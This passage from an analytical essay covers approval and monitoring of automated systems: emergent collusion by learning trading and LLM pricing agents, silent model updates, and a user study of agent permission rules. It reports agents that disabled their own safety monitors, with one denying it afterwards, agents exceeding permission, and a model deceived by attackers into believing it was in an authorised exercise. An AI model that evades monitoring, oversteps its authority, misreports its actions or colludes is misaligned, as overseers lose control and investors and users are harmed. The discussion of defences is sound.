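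With a lot of random trading, the programs could not learn enough from the price for punishment to work, but they still earned more than competing traders would have. If an aggressive order made a large loss through bad luck, the program underestimated how profitable such orders were and rarely tried them again, so it never corrected the mistake. If an order made a large profit through good luck, the program kept using it until its estimate became realistic. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them jointly. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Under both mechanisms, the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

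The five pre-trade controls in RTS 6 would not have prevented this, because they stop orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced, and these traders did harm by trading less. Someone reviewing either program alone would have found only a profit-seeking algorithm.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. The absence of communication and shared intent also makes accountability harder, because competition law mainly relies on evidence of one or the other.

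There are better reasons for caution. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and all the traders in it used the same algorithm with the same settings. At one round a second, even the shortest sessions would take more than three years of US trading days. Firms can run billions of rounds in a simulator, but a program that learns there to cooperate with a copy of itself may not cooperate with a rival's program in a real market.

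Newer methods may learn to set above-competitive prices much sooner than Q-learning. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which one did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that language models can skip this training altogether. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on such models also reached above-competitive prices. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high those prices were, and an approver could easily class such a change as minor.

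Whether automated agents collude or compete varies with the market and the model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions in which sellers' agents colluded more when they could communicate, and some models were more prone to collude than others. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), by contrast, a self-interested learning agent competed for business and won the largest market share.

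The best response is to test systems together and monitor the whole market. A firm can run a new algorithm against copies of itself and simulated rivals to see whether they earn more than they should under competition. But the firm doesn't have its real rivals' code, so an exchange or regulator has to look for signs of this across firms. Hiding past prices from every algorithm would be a drastic remedy, because many legitimate strategies depend on them.

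Separately approved systems can also share flaws. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Two departments might each approve a security tool and treat the other's as a backup, without knowing that both tools use the same model.

### The same name, a different system

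A firm can approve one system and later be running a different one under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step. The model may still have had the ability, but an approver who had tested the March version would have been wrong about what the June version would do.

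A firm can retest after a material change, as ESMA expects, only if it knows about the change. A provider may update the model behind an online service without telling its customers. The firm can ask for a fixed version in its contract. It can also send the service the same few hundred test cases every morning and suspend the system's permission if the answers change too much.

If a system retrains every night, suspending it after every change would make it useless. The firm could instead replay 10,000 past situations through each new version and count how many decisions differ from those of the last fully tested version. This would catch gradual drift, but only in the kinds of situation the firm has saved.

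Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model classify software tools by what they could do, such as deleting files or spending money. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different labels on different runs, while ten clear cases got the same labels every time. A firm therefore needs to repeat its tests, especially on borderline cases, before it can tell a change in the model from ordinary variation.

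### Agents that read permission too broadly

Software can enforce a limit of 500 shares by comparing two numbers. An agent built on a language model receives many of its instructions in words and has to work out what they permit.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding tasks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later denied what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

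OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own monitoring. It suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but it is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might help if the agents were merely too persistent in trying to finish the task, but if they tend to look for reasons to avoid oversight, they may just find different ones.

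*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of failure. In some scenarios, the instruction states a goal but leaves unclear how far the agent should go. In others, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or the agent comes across a forged approval. The benchmark counts exceeding permission as a failure even if no direct harm follows. This seems right, since an agent that deletes a file without permission may just have been lucky that nobody needed it.

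Attackers can also exploit how an agent interprets its instructions. Oktenli describes a cyber-attack on about thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli proposes enforcing permissions outside the model, at the point where the action takes effect. An agent whose account lacks permission to switch off monitoring can't do so, however it interprets its instructions.

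Approval in advance works best for specific actions. A general rule such as "never delete anything" has to be translated into a list of tools to block, and Yan used a language model for that step. In a simulation of such rules, the software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful blocks to 7%.

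### An experiment with written permissions

Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, compared written permissions with approval of each action. In it, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

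One group had to approve or refuse every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Before the day began, people in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically, but all five were necessary.

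| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

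After adjustment, the written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less excess action than approving everything did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The written rules cut requests by about 40% but did not reliably save time. In every group, the assistant completed nearly all necessary actions, and people felt about equally in control.

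The written rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a person when the action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excess actions in this group, 199 led to a request, and people approved 133 of those requests. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. People had therefore approved, when asked, 90% of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

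If these participants had approved requests at the same rate as the first group, only about 80 of the 199 would have gone ahead. The written rules would then have blocked about 61% of excess actions, slightly more than requiring approval for everything did. When a rule settled the matter in advance, it blocked 31 of 46 excess actions (67%), the highest rate in the experiment, though the people who wrote firm rules may have been more cautious to begin with.

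Yan's experiment can't show why people who had written "ask" approved more. They may have assumed that a request that got past their rules was probably acceptable. They were also inconsistent in 56 cases, saying before the day began that the assistant should never take an action and then writing a rule that led to a request for it. They approved 24 of those requests.

The study simulated a single day with no real money or data at stake. Yan also put some later participants in the written-rules group to increase its size, rather than assigning them at random. Among the 94 people who took part before that, the gap between written rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of those people had written rules.

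We can learn little from the results about whether professionals can set good limits. A trading firm writes numerical limits and tests them, and several parts of the firm review them, whereas Yan's participants had four broad categories and a few minutes. Most of their rules were "ask", which is not policy authorisation because it leaves the decision until later. A high-frequency trading firm cannot choose "ask" for each order, so it has to decide beforehand.

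Professionals do use "ask" rules elsewhere, though. A soft block on a trading screen is one, and Citigroup's trader overrode such a block in 2022 without reading all the warnings. A cyber-defence policy that refers every server isolation to the duty manager is another. The experiment gives organisations a reason to measure how often people refuse such requests before relying on them as a safeguard. There seems to be no comparable experiment with professional traders or security staff.

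### Which repairs have evidence behind them

If a permission expires after a year, a change that makes it unsafe will go unreviewed for six months on average. An algorithm that sends 30.6 million orders a day would send nearly 4 billion in that time. Expiry dates are useful against slow changes, such as a market gradually becoming less liquid, but not against sudden ones. There seems to be no published test of whether they reduce harm. If reviewers renew nearly every permission without new tests, a shorter expiry period will mostly create paperwork.

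**Staged release** has the most practical support, since software companies use it routinely and CrowdStrike adopted it for detection rules after its 2024 failure. This evidence comes from practice rather than from a controlled comparison in trading or cyber-defence. Suppose a company tries a new isolation policy on 100 of its 10,000 laptops for a day. If the policy wrongly isolates one laptop in 50 each day, the trial has an 87% chance of revealing the fault. If it wrongly isolates one in 5,000, the chance is only 2%, but the full release would wrongly isolate only about two laptops a day.

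Staged release is much less effective at catching problems that arise from interactions between systems. A trading program that learns has no similar program to collude with when it enters a competitive market alone, so it may look harmless until rivals adopt similar software.

A firm could give a system more authority as its measured record grows. This would replace opinion with evidence, but no one seems to have tested it for trading or containment systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that authority should not rise automatically as performance improves. A record describes one version of a system in the conditions it has met, so it should count for much less once the firm replaces the model.

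Yan's experiment also shows how a record of approvals can mislead. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower standing rule for the user to confirm. But people in the written-rules group approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages, even though the task did not require that access. Software that learned from their approvals might have proposed making the access permanent. The record should therefore consist of decisions that somebody has checked afterwards.

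A trigger reopens approval by suspending a permission when something measurable changes, such as the version of the model or the number of blocked orders. Suppose an algorithm averages two blocked orders a day, and the firm suspends it if the daily count reaches ten. If blocks occur independently, a false alarm would occur about once in 85 years of trading. If a fault raises the average to ten a day, the trigger has a 54% chance of catching it on the first day and a 79% chance by the end of the second. In practice blocks cluster on volatile days, so false alarms would be more common.

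Trading firms already use a simple trigger of this kind. Under RTS 6, a strategy that has run too many times stays off until a person turns it back on. Nobody seems to have tested whether triggers also lead people to reconsider the policy, not just restart the system. A count of blocked orders would also miss Dou and colleagues' colluding traders, because their orders would be too cautious for a size limit to block. To catch them, an exchange would need a trigger based on the whole market, such as a lasting rise in several firms' profits while prices become less accurate.
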